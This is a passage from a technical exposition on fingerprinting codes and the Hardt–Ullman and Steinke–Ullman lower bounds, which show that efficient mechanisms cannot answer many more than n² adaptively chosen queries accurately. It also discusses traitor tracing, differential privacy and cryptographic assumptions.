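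More columns make the difference clear. After 500 columns, user 1's score would average about 318 points, while user 3's would typically be within a few dozen points of zero.

### The score of an innocent user

The group never sees the bits of a user outside it, so the merged row would be the same if the code drew those bits afterwards. Once the merged row is fixed, that user's score is a sum of ℓ independent terms, one per column, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score therefore has a standard deviation of √ℓ.

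Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, argue that under reasonable assumptions these scores are approximately normal. The probability that an innocent user's score exceeds σ is then at most exp(−σ²/(2ℓ)). Let δ now stand for the chance the analyst is willing to take of accusing a given innocent user. The threshold should then be

σ = √(2ℓ·ln(1/δ))

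A full proof has to deal with columns whose bias is extremely close to 0 or 1. At p = 0.0001, a user with the rare bit gains or loses 100 points in one step. Steinke and Ullman therefore keep p between τ and 1 − τ, where τ is of order 1/n, so that no step is larger than 1/√τ. They prove that an innocent user's score after ℓ columns exceeds σ with probability at most

exp(−σ²/(4ℓ)) + exp(−σ·√τ/4)

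The threshold is at least of order n, so the second term is negligible. The first term has the same form as the normal bound, with a slightly worse constant.

### The total score of the group

The group members' scores cannot all behave like this, because their total grows at a constant average rate whatever strategy the group uses, as long as the merged row is consistent.

In a single column, the group's strategy is a function f that turns the n bits of its members into one answer. Let g(p) be the average answer when the bias is p. The key lemma relates the group's expected gain in that column to the derivative of g:

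E[ f(c)·(φ(c₁) + … + φ(cₙ)) ] = g′(p)·√(p(1−p))

The proof is short. Suppose m of the n members have +1. A column with these bits has probability p^m·(1−p)^(n−m), and differentiating this with respect to p multiplies it by m/p − (n−m)/(1−p). Therefore

g′(p) = E[ f(c)·( m/p − (n−m)/(1−p) ) ]

The standardized bits of the group add up to

m·√((1−p)/p) − (n−m)·√(p/(1−p)) = √(p(1−p))·( m/p − (n−m)/(1−p) )

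which is the same expression multiplied by √(p(1−p)). The lemma follows. It requires that f does not depend on p, which is why the code keeps the biases secret. The group can estimate p from its own bits, but any such estimate is already part of f.

Steinke and Ullman prove the lemma with a form of Fourier analysis. In *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, Lyu and Talwar (2024) differentiate the probabilities directly, as above, and extend the argument to tables whose columns are not independent.

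The group gains points on average at biases where a small increase in p makes the answer +1 more likely. To find its average gain over all biases, multiply the right-hand side of the lemma by the density 1/(π·√(p(1−p))) and integrate. The square roots cancel, leaving

(1/π)·∫₀¹ g′(p) dp = (g(1) − g(0))/π

At p = 0 every member has −1, so a consistent answer must be −1 and g(0) = −1. Likewise, g(1) = 1 because every member has +1 at p = 1. The average gain is therefore 2/π, or about 0.64, points per column.

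This number is 2/π regardless of what the group does at biases in between. A large group that takes a majority vote gains nearly all its points in columns whose bias p is close to 1/2, where a small change in p tips the majority, while a group that copies one member gains them across the whole range of biases.

Adding noise does not help the mechanism either, because the lemma holds for every f that a noisy mechanism might choose at random. The expected total is the same as long as the rounded answers remain consistent. Keeping p between τ and 1 − τ reduces this total slightly, because g(τ) may be slightly above −1 and g(1−τ) slightly below 1. With τ = 1/(8n), the group still gains at least 0.48 points per column.

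### Why the code needs about n² columns

After ℓ columns, the group's expected total is 2ℓ/π. The actual total varies, but Steinke and Ullman show that it rarely falls short by more than about √(nℓ), which is small compared with ℓ once ℓ is of order n². At least one of the n members must have a score no lower than the group's average, which is about 2ℓ/(πn). This average grows in proportion to ℓ, whereas an innocent user's score grows only as √ℓ. For a group of 100, the two compare as follows:

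| Columns (ℓ) | Standard deviation of an innocent user's score | Average score within the group |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 64 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 637 |
| 341,000 | 584 | 2,171 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 6,366 |

With 10,000 columns, a group that spreads its points evenly is hidden among the innocent users. Tracing becomes reliable when the group's average reaches the threshold σ. Setting 2ℓ/(πn) equal to √(2ℓ·ln(1/δ)) and solving for ℓ gives

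ℓ = (π²/2)·n²·ln(1/δ)

For n = 100 and δ = 1/1000, this is about 341,000 columns. The n² arises because the members can split their points among all n of them, so √ℓ must be of order n before the average member's score stands out from a random walk.

The constant π²/2, about 4.93, comes from the normal approximation. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) gives the same value for large groups and reports that no code can have a constant below 2. Earlier proofs gave much larger constants, including one of 85 mentioned in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011). Tardos had already shown that no code could be shorter than his by more than a constant factor. The length of his code is roughly the square root of the length of Boneh and Shaw's.

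A distributor who wants to avoid accusing any innocent customer has to make δ much smaller than 1/N, which multiplies the length by about log N. Steinke and Ullman can tolerate some false accusations, because a few wrongly accused records barely affect a query's population average. They set δ to 1/1000, so the length is of order n².

### Earlier use in privacy

Before anyone applied these codes to adaptive queries, Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013) used them in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* to show how much data a differentially private algorithm needs. They take a data set whose n records are rows of a fingerprinting code with d columns, and suppose that a private algorithm reports the fraction of ones in each column to within 1/3. The rounded answers are then consistent, so the tracing algorithm usually names someone in the data set, and at least one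 person must be named with probability of order 1/n.

If we replace that person's record with a dummy, the person is no longer in the group, so the tracing algorithm should almost never name them. But differential privacy does not allow the probability of naming them to fall that far when only one record changes, so the private algorithm cannot exist.

A code with d columns can trace groups of about √d, so a private algorithm needs at least about √d records, up to logarithmic factors, to estimate the averages of d attributes. Without privacy, on the order of log d records are enough. Bun and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any lower bound of this kind yields a weak form of fingerprinting code.

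They credit Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor and colleagues with first using a cryptographic relative of these codes against private algorithms, in 2009. They also mention a close resemblance to attacks that Nils Homer and colleagues used in 2008 to violate the privacy of public genetic data.

Many later proofs drop the code and keep only the correlation argument, now known as a fingerprinting lemma. In Lyu and Talwar's version, the records' total score must be at least of order d, while privacy limits each record's expected share to about ε√d, so there must be at least about √d/ε records. This approach is simpler, but *Smooth Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Algorithms via Padding-and-Permuting Fingerprinting Codes* (2023) points out that a fingerprinting lemma assumes accurate answers in all columns, whereas a code needs them only where the records agree.

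### Codes that tolerate errors

So far the mechanism's answers have been close to the averages on its sample, but the accuracy game only requires them to be close to the population averages, which can differ. Suppose an analyst has traced all but five of the records in the sample and wants to trace another. If a query is +1 on 40% of the population, there is a 1% chance that it is +1 on all five. The population average is −0.2, so a perfectly accurate answer rounds to −1, which is inconsistent with these five records. Hardt and Ullman therefore need a code that still works when only 99% of the columns are consistent.

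Tardos's code does not have this property when the group is large. With the density given above, all members of a group of 10,000 have the same bit in only about 1.1% of the columns. A group allowed to break the consistency rule in that many columns could ignore the rule altogether.

Bun and colleagues fixed this by inserting extra columns at random positions, in which every user has +1 or every user has −1. The group cannot distinguish these from ordinary columns in which its members happen to agree. If it gave the wrong bit in most of those ordinary columns, it would also give the wrong bit in most of the extra columns, which are numerous enough that it would exceed the permitted number of errors. Their code tolerates errors in one column out of 75.

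Steinke and Ullman make at least three quarters of the columns extra ones and can tolerate any fraction of errors β below one half. The length is then of order

n²·ln(1/δ) / (1/2 − β)⁴

No code could tolerate errors in half the columns, because a mechanism could answer by coin flips without using its data. It would be wrong in at most half the columns on average, and its answers would contain no information about which records are in the sample.

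### One batch identifies one record

In the three-user example, user 2 is in the sample but ends up with −2 points. More columns would not help, because the mechanism copies user 1's bits and its answers do not depend on user 2's. User 2's score is a random walk, like user 3's, and no tracing method could tell the two users apart. A single batch of columns therefore guarantees only that the analyst can identify one member of the sample.

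Identifying one record does not make any answer wrong, because the analyst can draw the whole table before asking the first query, and plain sample averages can accurately answer the fixed list of queries given by its columns. To force an error, the analyst must find nearly all of the sample and use what it learns from the code to choose later queries. Hardt and Ullman run a new code for each record they want to recover, while Steinke and Ullman use a single code and cut off each user as soon as that user's score passes the threshold.

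## The Hardt–Ullman lower bound: recovering the sample one record at a time

Hardt and Ullman run one fingerprinting code after another to recover nearly the whole sample, then force a wrong answer. They prove that if one-way functions exist, no computationally efficient mechanism with n records can accurately answer n^(3+o(1)) adaptively chosen queries. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows and absorbs constant and logarithmic factors. A mechanism is computationally efficient if its time to answer a query grows at most polynomially with the number of records, their length and the size of the query's description.

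For a million queries, the resulting bound of k^(1/3) is 100 records, compared with 1,000 for √k, ignoring constants in both cases.

The halving attack needs unlimited computing power, but Hardt and Ullman's analyst runs in polynomial time. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023) point out in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* that this one analyst defeats every efficient mechanism, even one whose designer knows the analyst's program.

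### The attack on natural mechanisms

The attack is simplest against a natural mechanism. It then needs no cryptography, and it works however much computing power the mechanism has. Queries take the values 0 and 1 again, and the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Let the population be uniform over the numbers from 1 to 2000n. The mechanism receives n of them.
2. Draw a new fingerprinting code with one row for each of the 2000n possible records.
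3. Ask the columns of the code as queries, one after another, but set the value to 0 on every record traced in earlier rounds.
4. Run the tracing algorithm on the answers and add the record it names to the list of traced records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been n − 500 rounds.
6. Ask one final query.

If the mechanism's sample has 10,000 records, the population has 20 million members and the analyst goes through 9,500 rounds. At the end, the analyst still doesn't know at most 500 of the records in the sample.

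In the earlier example, no tracing method could find user 2 because the mechanism always copied user 1's bits. Step 3 solves this by making every later query 0 on user 1's record once the analyst has traced user 1. Copying that record would then give the answer 0 even for a column that is 1 on nearly the whole population. To stay accurate, the mechanism has to use other records, and the analyst uses the next code to trace one of them.

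A mechanism that always averages over its whole sample fails long before the final query. Once the analyst has traced half the sample, a column that is 0 on the traced records and 1 on all others has a population average of almost 1 but a sample average of 1/2. A better mechanism can identify the traced records, because their values are 0 throughout a round, and average over the rest. But it then loses one useful record each round, until only about 500 remain, however many it started with.

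### The final query

The analyst now tosses a coin. If it comes up heads, the final query is 0 on every record. If it comes up tails, the analyst picks one in 500 of the possible records at random. The query is then 1 on the picked records that haven't already been traced, and 0 on all others.

After heads, the population average is exactly 0. After tails, it is close to 1/500, or 0.002. At most n − 500 of the 2000n records in the population have been traced, so removing them lowers the average by at most 1/2000, and the average after tails is at least 0.0015. An answer with an error of at most 1/2000 must therefore be at most 0.0005 after heads and at least 0.001 after tails.

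The mechanism has to distinguish the two cases using at most 500 untraced records. After tails, each of these has a 499 in 500 chance of lying outside the chosen set, and all 500 lie outside it with probability about 37%. The query is then 0 on the whole sample, as it is after heads, so a natural mechanism must answer the same way in both cases. Its best policy is to answer 0 whenever the query is 0 on the whole sample, which makes it wrong in about 18% of games. Hardt and Ullman require the probability of failure to tend to zero as n grows, so any constant probability of error contradicts accuracy.

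The mechanism can avoid this only by giving a bad answer earlier, in which case the analyst has already won.

The final query forces only a small error. For queries fixed in advance, the sample-size formula requires 7.4 million records to answer just one query to within 1/2000 with a 5% chance of failure. At this accuracy, the attack therefore matters only for samples of millions of records. A denser set would force a larger error, but less often. If the analyst picked one record in 100, there would be only a 0.7% chance that the set contained none of the 500 untraced records.

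### From the population to the sample

Tracing works only if the answers are consistent with the sample, whereas accuracy requires the answers to be close to the population averages. Hardt and Ullman count an answer as consistent with a column if it is within 1/3 of the column's average over the untraced records in the sample. For example, if those records all have the value 1, a consistent answer must be at least 2/3, which rounds to 1.

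Three differences separate the answer from this average:

- An accurate answer lies within 1/12 of the query's population average. (Only the final query needs the finer accuracy of 1/2000.)
- Setting the traced records to 0 changes the population average by at most 1/2000, because the traced records are such a small part of the population. The proof allows 1/12 for this as well.
- The average of the column over all 2000n possible records differs from its average over the untraced records in the sample. The proof allows 1/6 for this difference.

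Together these come to at most 1/3. The first two bounds hold for every query, but the third can fail by chance. Each record's bit is an independent draw with the column's bias, so by Hoeffding's inequality the average over u records misses the bias by more than 1/12 with probability at most

2·exp(−2u/144) = 2·exp(−u/72)

With 500 untraced records this probability is about 0.2%, and for the whole population it is far smaller. Hardt and Ullman round both probabilities up to 1/400, so a column violates the third bound with probability at most 1/200, and on average at most 0.5% of the columns do. A code has so many independent columns that the proportion almost never reaches 1%.

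This is few enough for the error-tolerant code of Bun and colleagues. The recovery stops with several hundred records still unknown because, with 300 untraced records, the same formula allows 3% of the columns to be inconsistent, which is more than the code is guaranteed to tolerate.

The calculation also requires the bits in a column to be independent of which records remain untraced. This holds because the analyst draws a new code in each round. If the analyst reused a code, the earlier answers that determined which records to remove would carry information about the code's rows.

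### Why the exponent is 3

Each round takes one query per column. The code in the proof can trace any group among its 2000n users, which requires on the order of (2000n)² columns, ignoring logarithmic factors. The n − 500 rounds and the final query therefore take on the order of n³ queries in total.

Most of the constant is avoidable, because the group never has more than n members and the code needs only enough columns for a group of that size. For a sample of 10,000 records, the formula (π²/2)·n²·ln(1/δ) from the previous section gives about 15 billion columns per code when δ is small enough to make any false accusation in the whole attack unlikely. The whole attack then takes about 140 trillion queries, even without the extra columns that make a code robust. The guarantee for noisy answers covers on the order of n² queries, and n² is 100 million for this sample.

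Using shorter codes as the number of untraced records falls would reduce the number of queries only by a factor of about three, because 1² + 2² + … + n² is about n³/3. To reduce the exponent to 2, the analyst has to recover the whole sample with about as many queries as this attack uses for one record. Steinke and Ullman found a way to do this a few months later.

### Evaluating a query outside the sample

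Reporting sample averages, with or without noise, is a natural mechanism, but private multiplicative weights is not, because it evaluates each query on every possible record. The accuracy game allows this: the mechanism receives each query as a description of a function, which it may evaluate on records outside its sample.

A mechanism could defeat the attack above by ignoring its sample and answering each query with the query's average over all the numbers from 1 to 2000n. If the population is uniform over these numbers, every answer is exactly right. Such a mechanism would be useless for any other population, but a lower bound for all mechanisms has to cover it.

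Hardt and Ullman therefore hide the query's values on records outside the sample from the mechanism. The analyst assigns a secret key, a random string of bits, to each of the 2000n numbers. Each record is now a number paired with its key, and the mechanism receives n of these pairs. To ask about a column of the code, the analyst encrypts each number's bit with that number's key and includes all 2000n encrypted bits in the description of the query. For each pair, the query looks up the number's encrypted bit and decrypts it with the key.

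The query has the same value as before on every record in the population, so the population averages and the calculations above do not change. The mechanism has the keys for its own records and can decrypt their bits, but for any other record it has only the encrypted bit. Evaluating the query with a guessed key does not help it find the true value. An efficient mechanism must therefore behave like a natural one. Designers of traitor-tracing schemes, which protect digital content, had already combined fingerprinting codes with encryption in this way.

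To prove that the encryption is sufficient, Hardt and Ullman compare the attack with an ideal version in which the analyst encrypts a 0 for every record outside the sample, whatever the code says. The queries in the ideal version contain no information about those records' rows of the code, so the proof for natural mechanisms applies. If a mechanism did noticeably better in the real attack, for instance by hiding more than 500 of its records from the analyst, then running the mechanism and the analyst together would efficiently distinguish encryptions of the code from encryptions of zeros without the keys. A secure encryption scheme rules this out by definition.

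The theorem covers only efficient mechanisms because this argument relies on the security of the scheme. A mechanism with unlimited time could break the scheme by trying every possible key.

The analyst in this attack creates all the keys and so knows the population completely. Nissim and colleagues object that such an analyst would have little reason to query a mechanism that holds only a finite sample. They also show that order n² queries, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to defeat an efficient mechanism when the analyst starts without the keys, but their proof assumes that public-key encryption exists, which is stronger than assuming one-way functions.

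### One-way functions and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A suitable encryption scheme exists if one-way functions exist. Proving that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, efficient algorithms could invert every efficiently computable function.

Ordinary one-way functions only need to resist algorithms that run in polynomial time. To be sure of this security, the analyst must use keys of length at least some small fixed power of n, and the records must be long enough to contain them. Hardt and Ullman also state that the theorem holds for much shorter records, whose length d in bits grows only slightly faster than log n. According to a footnote, this requires exponentially hard one-way functions, which take at least 2^(cλ) steps to invert on inputs of λ bits, for some constant c > 0. If breaking a λ-bit key takes that long, no algorithm that runs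 in time polynomial in n can break a key whose length grows slightly faster than log n.

Records could not be much shorter than this, because when d is proportional to log n, the number of possible records is only polynomial in n, and an efficient mechanism can go through all of them.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a hypothesis that resembles this stronger assumption. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made up of three-variable clauses has a solution. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cv) steps on formulas with v variables, for some constant c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that takes fewer steps than this for every c, once v is large enough, and also counts the solutions. According to Computational Complexity's *The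 Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps of about

2^(O(v·log log v/√(log v)))

This is still far more than any polynomial, so the result does not refute ordinary one-way functions, and the n^(3+o(1)) theorem stands as before.

Exponentially hard functions are a closer case. Inverting a function on λ bits can be written as a 3-SAT problem, but the formula needs variables for the steps of the computation as well as for the input. Fortnow explains that the new algorithm brings no improvement for problems such as Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The post does not discuss one-way functions, but it reports a related result, observed by Bernardo Subercaseaux, that has a consequence for them. A computer that may guess, and takes T steps,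 can be replaced by an ordinary one that takes about

2^(O(T·(log log T)³/√(log T)))

steps, where both are multitape Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer.

If such a machine computes a function on λ bits in a number of steps proportional to λ, the result gives a way to find an input for a given output, one bit at a time, in fewer than 2^(cλ) steps for any c > 0 and large enough λ. The function then cannot be exponentially hard to invert. If computing the function takes λ² steps, however, the formula gives more than 2^λ steps, and trying every input is faster. Exponentially hard one-way functions may still exist among functions that take noticeably more than linear time to compute, and Hardt and Ullman do not require theirs to be faster than that.

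If no exponentially hard functions existed, the records in the attack would have to be longer, but the number of queries would not change. For example, if inverting a function took only about 2^(√λ) steps, keys slightly longer than (log n)² bits would be enough.

The new algorithms also don't threaten keys in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula large enough for the algorithm to improve on exhaustive search.

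### Long keys in place of an assumption

A second theorem needs no unproved assumption and applies to mechanisms with unlimited computing power. Its proof replaces the encryption scheme with a one-time pad, which uses a fresh random key bit for every bit of the message. The analyst publishes the code's bit unchanged if the key bit is 0 and reversed if it is 1.

Suppose the published bit for some record is 1. A mechanism that holds the record can read the key bit for this query. If that bit is also 1, the mechanism can compute the query's value, which is 0. For a mechanism without the record, the key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is the value. More computing power does not help, because the published bit contains no information about the value.

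The attack requires long records because each record needs a new key bit for every query. A record must therefore have at least as many bits as the attack has queries, so the theorem applies to records of n^(3+o(1)) bits. For 1,000 records, n³ bits is 125 megabytes per record, before constants and logarithmic factors.

This does not contradict the guarantee for private multiplicative weights, which requires a sample of at least order √d. For d = n³, that minimum is of order n^1.5, more than the n records available.

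Hardt and Ullman mention genome-wide association studies as a real case in which records are very long relative to the sample size. These studies look for positions in the genome that are related to a disease. In 2014, such a study often had only a few hundred patients, particularly if the disease was rare, but millions of relevant positions. The resolution of genome data was also rising faster than the number of patients.

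For 200 patients, n³ is 8 million, which is similar to the number of positions. But the attack in the proof applies only to data sets with more than 500 records, and for 600 records it would need at least 216 million bits per record. It also relies on a population in which every record contains random bits chosen independently of all the others, unlike genomes. The example shows that records can be long enough that the known guarantees don't cover a data set, but it is not evidence that an analyst could carry out this attack on patients' genomes.

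### Reconstruction of the sample

Before the final query, the analyst knows nearly every record in the sample. If the records describe people, this is a serious breach of privacy, even if no answer has been wrong.

Hardt and Ullman turn this into a separate theorem. An attacker chooses 2n records, and the mechanism receives a random half of them. After asking its queries, the attacker outputs a list of records. The mechanism is blatantly non-private if some attacker's list almost always differs from the mechanism's sample by at most n/100 records. For example, if a hospital held data on 10,000 patients out of 20,000 candidates, such an attacker could almost always name at least 9,900 of the 10,000.

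In this theorem, an answer is accurate if it is close to the query's average on the sample. A version about population averages would apply to no efficient mechanism, since the first theorem shows that none can answer so many queries accurately. A mechanism can easily report sample averages, so the question is what these averages reveal about the sample.

The attack runs 0.99n rounds of tracing and omits the final query. After r successful rounds, r of the n records have the value 0 in every query, so the analyst multiplies each answer by n/(n − r) to get the average over the rest. This factor reaches about 100 by the end, so answers that were within 1/300 of the sample averages are still within 1/3 after the correction, which is just accurate enough for tracing. Therefore, if one-way functions exist, every efficient mechanism that answers n^(3+o(1)) adaptive queries with this accuracy reveals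 almost its entire sample.

Jonathan Ullman proved in 2013 that efficient differentially private mechanisms cannot accurately answer n^(2+o(1)) queries, even when the list is fixed in advance. But differential privacy is strict, and a mechanism can violate it without revealing much about anyone. The Hardt–Ullman theorem also rules out efficient mechanisms that only prevent wholesale reconstruction of the sample, but it needs adaptive queries and about n times as many of them. If records are n^(3+o(1)) bits long, one-time pads extend the theorem to mechanisms with unlimited computing power and remove the need to assume that one-way functions exist.

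## The Steinke–Ullman lower bound: the square root of the number of queries

Hardt and Ullman use about n² queries to recover each of n records, or about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman recover the whole sample with a single code that has on the order of n² columns. Their analyst keeps a running score for every possible record, removes a record from all later queries once its score passes the threshold, and continues with the same code and scores.

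### Tracing pirates during a broadcast

This method also comes from copy protection. A film distributor can examine a pirated copy only after the customers have received all the marks. But if pirates put each episode of a television series online before the next one airs, the television company can identify some of them midway through the series and cancel their subscriptions.

Fiat and Tassa (2003), in *Dynamic Traitor Tracing*, introduced schemes for this setting that never accuse an innocent customer. Such a scheme needs more than p versions of each segment to catch p pirates. With only p versions, at least two people in a group of the p pirates and one innocent customer must receive the same version. If the pirates always release a version shared within this group, any of the p + 1 people could be the innocent customer, so the company can never be sure that someone is a pirate. With 2p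 + 1 versions, one of Fiat and Tassa's schemes finds all the pirates among N customers in about p·log N segments.

An analyst who rounds every answer to +1 or −1 has only two versions, so some risk of false accusations is unavoidable. Tassa's *Low Bandwidth Dynamic Traitor Tracing Schemes* gave the first two-version scheme by combining one of the earlier schemes with Boneh and Shaw's code. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes*, by Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues (2011), put the length of Tassa's scheme at order n⁴ for a group of n, apart from logarithmic factors, or n³ if Tardos's code replaces Boneh and Shaw's. Hardt and Ullman later obtained the same exponent, 3. Laarhoven and colleagues reduced the length to order n² by making Tardos's code interactive, and Steinke and Ullman use a close variant of this interactive code with a new proof.

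### The game, round by round

An interactive fingerprinting code is a strategy for the tracer in the following game. There are N users, and n of them form a group that the tracer does not know. In each round:

1. The tracer issues a column, which contains one bit, +1 or −1, for each user.
2. The group sees the bits of its remaining members and no others.
3. The group answers +1 or −1.
4. The tracer accuses any number of users, possibly none, and cuts them off. The group no longer sees their bits.

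An answer is consistent if at least one of the N users has that bit in the column, so the group can give an inconsistent answer only in a constant column, where everyone has the same bit. The tracer must force inconsistent answers in more than a fraction β of the rounds while accusing at most a fraction δ of the innocent users. If β = 0, one inconsistent answer is enough.

A successful tracer must find the whole group, although this is not explicit in the definition. As long as one member remains, the group can copy that member's bit, and this answer is always consistent.

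As before, the analyst plays the tracer and encrypts the columns, and the mechanism's sample is the group. Only the definition of consistency changes. Hardt and Ullman compare each answer with the untraced records in the sample, so their analyst has to stop while several hundred of these remain. Steinke and Ullman use all N possible records for the comparison, which lets the analyst continue until it has traced the whole sample.

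### One code in place of n

Under Tardos's scoring rule, a group with consistent answers gains about 2/π points per column in total. In the normal approximation, tracing one of its n members takes

ℓ = (π²/2)·n²·ln(1/δ) columns, with a threshold of σ = π·n·ln(1/δ)

If the mechanism always copies the same record, that record's score passes the threshold after only ℓ/n columns. Hardt and Ullman still run the code to its end, though the remaining columns do not help them identify any other record. If the mechanism instead spreads the points evenly across the sample, every record in it finishes the code with a score near the threshold, but Hardt and Ullman identify only one record, discard all these scores and start again from zero.

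If the analyst keeps the scores and cuts off records immediately, each record in the sample can take about σ points before it drops out, and the whole sample can take about nσ. The points arrive at 2/π per column however the mechanism distributes them. The sample is therefore used up after about

nσ / (2/π) = (π/2)·n·π·n·ln(1/δ) = ℓ

columns. A code that is just long enough to catch one member at the end is thus also long enough to catch every member if the tracer acts at once.

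Laarhoven and colleagues simulated this for 25 pirates among a million users, with error probabilities of 1 in 1,000. They proved that 116,561 columns are enough to catch all 25. The ordinary code needs 109,585 columns to guarantee catching at least one, so running it 25 times would take about 2.7 million. In the simulations, the pirates either copied a randomly chosen member in each column or copied one member until the tracer cut that member off, then moved on to the next. Under both strategies, the tracer caught the whole group in fewer than 95,000 columns.

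Hardt and Ullman needed a new code in each round to keep the columns independent of the earlier answers. With a continuous code, the analyst can instead draw each column, with its own secret bias, just before using it, so that the column is independent of everything the mechanism has learned by then. According to Laarhoven and colleagues, the tracer would still catch the whole group even if the pirates learned each column's bias right after answering it.

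### Two bounds on the same total

To prove that the mechanism must fail, Steinke and Ullman assume that all its answers are consistent and bound the total score of the sample in two ways.

The first bound comes from the correlation lemma. If the answers are consistent, the total grows at a constant average rate, so after ℓ columns it is at least a fixed multiple of ℓ, except with tiny probability.

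The second comes from the accusations. The analyst cuts off a record when its score passes σ, so its score then exceeds σ by at most one step. From then on the mechanism no longer receives the record's bits, so the record's score moves like that of an innocent user, with no tendency to rise. (The proof keeps counting these scores because the lemma is about the total for the whole original sample.) Steinke and Ullman allow nσ for the scores up to the threshold, nσ for the steps that cross it and nσ for later random movement, so the total is at most 3nσ, again except with tiny probability.

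Steinke and Ullman choose ℓ and σ so that the two bounds contradict each other. For a sample of 100 records, with β = 0 and δ = 1/1000, their formulas give about 37.7 billion columns and a threshold of about 5 million points. If all the answers were consistent, the sample would have at least 3.0 billion points at the end. But the accusations limit it to 1.5 billion, so the mechanism must have given an inconsistent answer.

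The square root in the bound also follows from this comparison. Over k columns, an innocent user's score typically moves by about √k, so the threshold must be at least of that order. A sample of n records can then accumulate about n·√k points in total, while consistent answers add points in proportion to k. The mechanism can therefore keep giving consistent answers for k queries only if n·√k is at least of order k, so n must be at least of order √k.

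### What the constant columns do

The group in the example gains far fewer than 2/π points per column because only a quarter of the columns are ordinary. With β = 0, three eighths of the columns are +1 for every user and another three eighths are −1. These columns add nothing to anyone's score.

The extra columns are necessary even when the mechanism is not allowed any mistakes. The population has 2,000 possible records for each record in the sample, and the probability that an ordinary column is constant on all of them is below e^(−250). Practically any string of answers would therefore count as consistent if there were only ordinary columns. The extra columns force the mechanism to give the shared bit whenever all its remaining records agree, because the column may be constant, and doing so in ordinary columns earns points.

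Steinke and Ullman combine the two possibilities into one quantity by counting each wrong answer on a constant column as about 0.42 points. The table shows the average of this quantity per column for three types of mechanism. The averages leave out a small correction that arises because the biases of ordinary columns stay slightly away from 0 and 1.

| Answer when all remaining records agree | Points for the sample | Share of wrong answers | Points plus 0.42 × wrong answers |
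|---|---|---|---|
| The shared bit | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| +1 in every column | 0 | 3/8 | 0.16 |
| The opposite of the shared bit | −0.16 | 3/4 | 0.16 |

The sum is the same in each case. Steinke and Ullman prove that, after the correction, it grows by at least 0.12 per column on average for every strategy, so a mechanism can avoid earning points only by giving wrong answers.

This is also why the attack works when the mechanism may give some wrong answers. If a fraction β of the answers may be wrong, the share of constant columns is 3/4 + β/2. Once the analyst has found the entire sample, the mechanism can only guess, so it is wrong in half of the constant columns, or 3/8 + β/4 of all columns. This exceeds β for every β below 1/2. For example, if β = 0.4, 95% of the columns are constant and the mechanism is wrong in 47.5% of all columns.

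A larger β leaves fewer ordinary columns that can add to the sample's score, so the code has to be longer. Allowing 40% wrong answers makes it 625 times as long as allowing none, and allowing 49% makes it about 6 million times as long.

### The theorem

In the full attack, the analyst uses the same kind of population as Hardt and Ullman, with N = 2000n records that contain secret keys, and again sets each query to 0 on the records accused so far. Steinke and Ullman prove the following:

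If one-way functions exist, then for every β < 1/2 there is a number of queries ℓ of order

n² / (1/2 − β)⁴

such that no computationally efficient mechanism with n records is accurate for ℓ adaptively chosen queries. The queries take values between −1 and 1. A mechanism counts as accurate here if, against every analyst, it has at least a 50% chance of answering all but a fraction β of the queries to within 0.99.

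An error of 0.99 is almost the largest that makes sense, because a mechanism that always answers 0 is never off by more than 1 and needs no data. On the scale from 0 to 1 used in the earlier sections, the tolerance is 0.495, and a mechanism that always answers 1/2 is never off by more than 0.5. In most ordinary columns, a mechanism may answer with either sign and still be within the tolerance. For example, if the bias is 0.1, the population average is about −0.8, so an answer of +0.1 is within the tolerance.

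On constant columns, however, the tolerance of 0.99 is just small enough to guarantee the correct sign. The analyst accuses at most the n records in the sample and, except with negligible probability, at most N/1000 others. Together these are less than 0.2% of the population. A column that was +1 everywhere therefore still has an average above 0.998 after the analyst sets the accused records to 0. Any answer within 0.99 of this average is positive and rounds to +1.

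Hardt and Ullman's attack needed a separate final query and forced an error of only about 1/2000. In the new attack, the error arises during the tracing, when the mechanism runs out of records whose values it can use. Once there are enough queries, the mechanism cannot answer even 60% of them accurately.

### Without a computational assumption

As in Hardt and Ullman's second theorem, replacing the encryption scheme with one-time pads extends the result to mechanisms with unlimited computing power. Because the attack now uses only order n² queries, order n² bits per record are enough, instead of about n³. For 1,000 records, this is 125 kilobytes per record instead of 125 megabytes, ignoring constants.

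Records could not be much shorter than this. When records have d bits, private multiplicative weights can answer k queries to constant accuracy with a sample of order √d·log k. If d were of order n^1.9, this would be about n^0.95·log k, which is less than n when n is large, even if k were far above n².

### The exponent is settled

If a mechanism can answer at most a constant times n² queries from n records, then answering k queries takes at least a constant times √k records. At constant accuracy, the noise mechanism needs √k records, up to logarithmic factors. Steinke and Ullman compare the two rates in *Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, a poster about the result. For efficient mechanisms at fixed accuracy, the exponent of k is therefore 1/2, and only constants and logarithmic factors remain open.

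The noise mechanism is also differentially private. The accuracy game does not require privacy, but dropping it would not let an efficient mechanism answer many more queries in the worst case, because the lower bound applies whether or not a mechanism is private. Steinke and Ullman conclude that, in the worst case, an efficient mechanism for arbitrary adaptive queries "may as well be differentially private". They leave open whether the same is true in more restricted settings.

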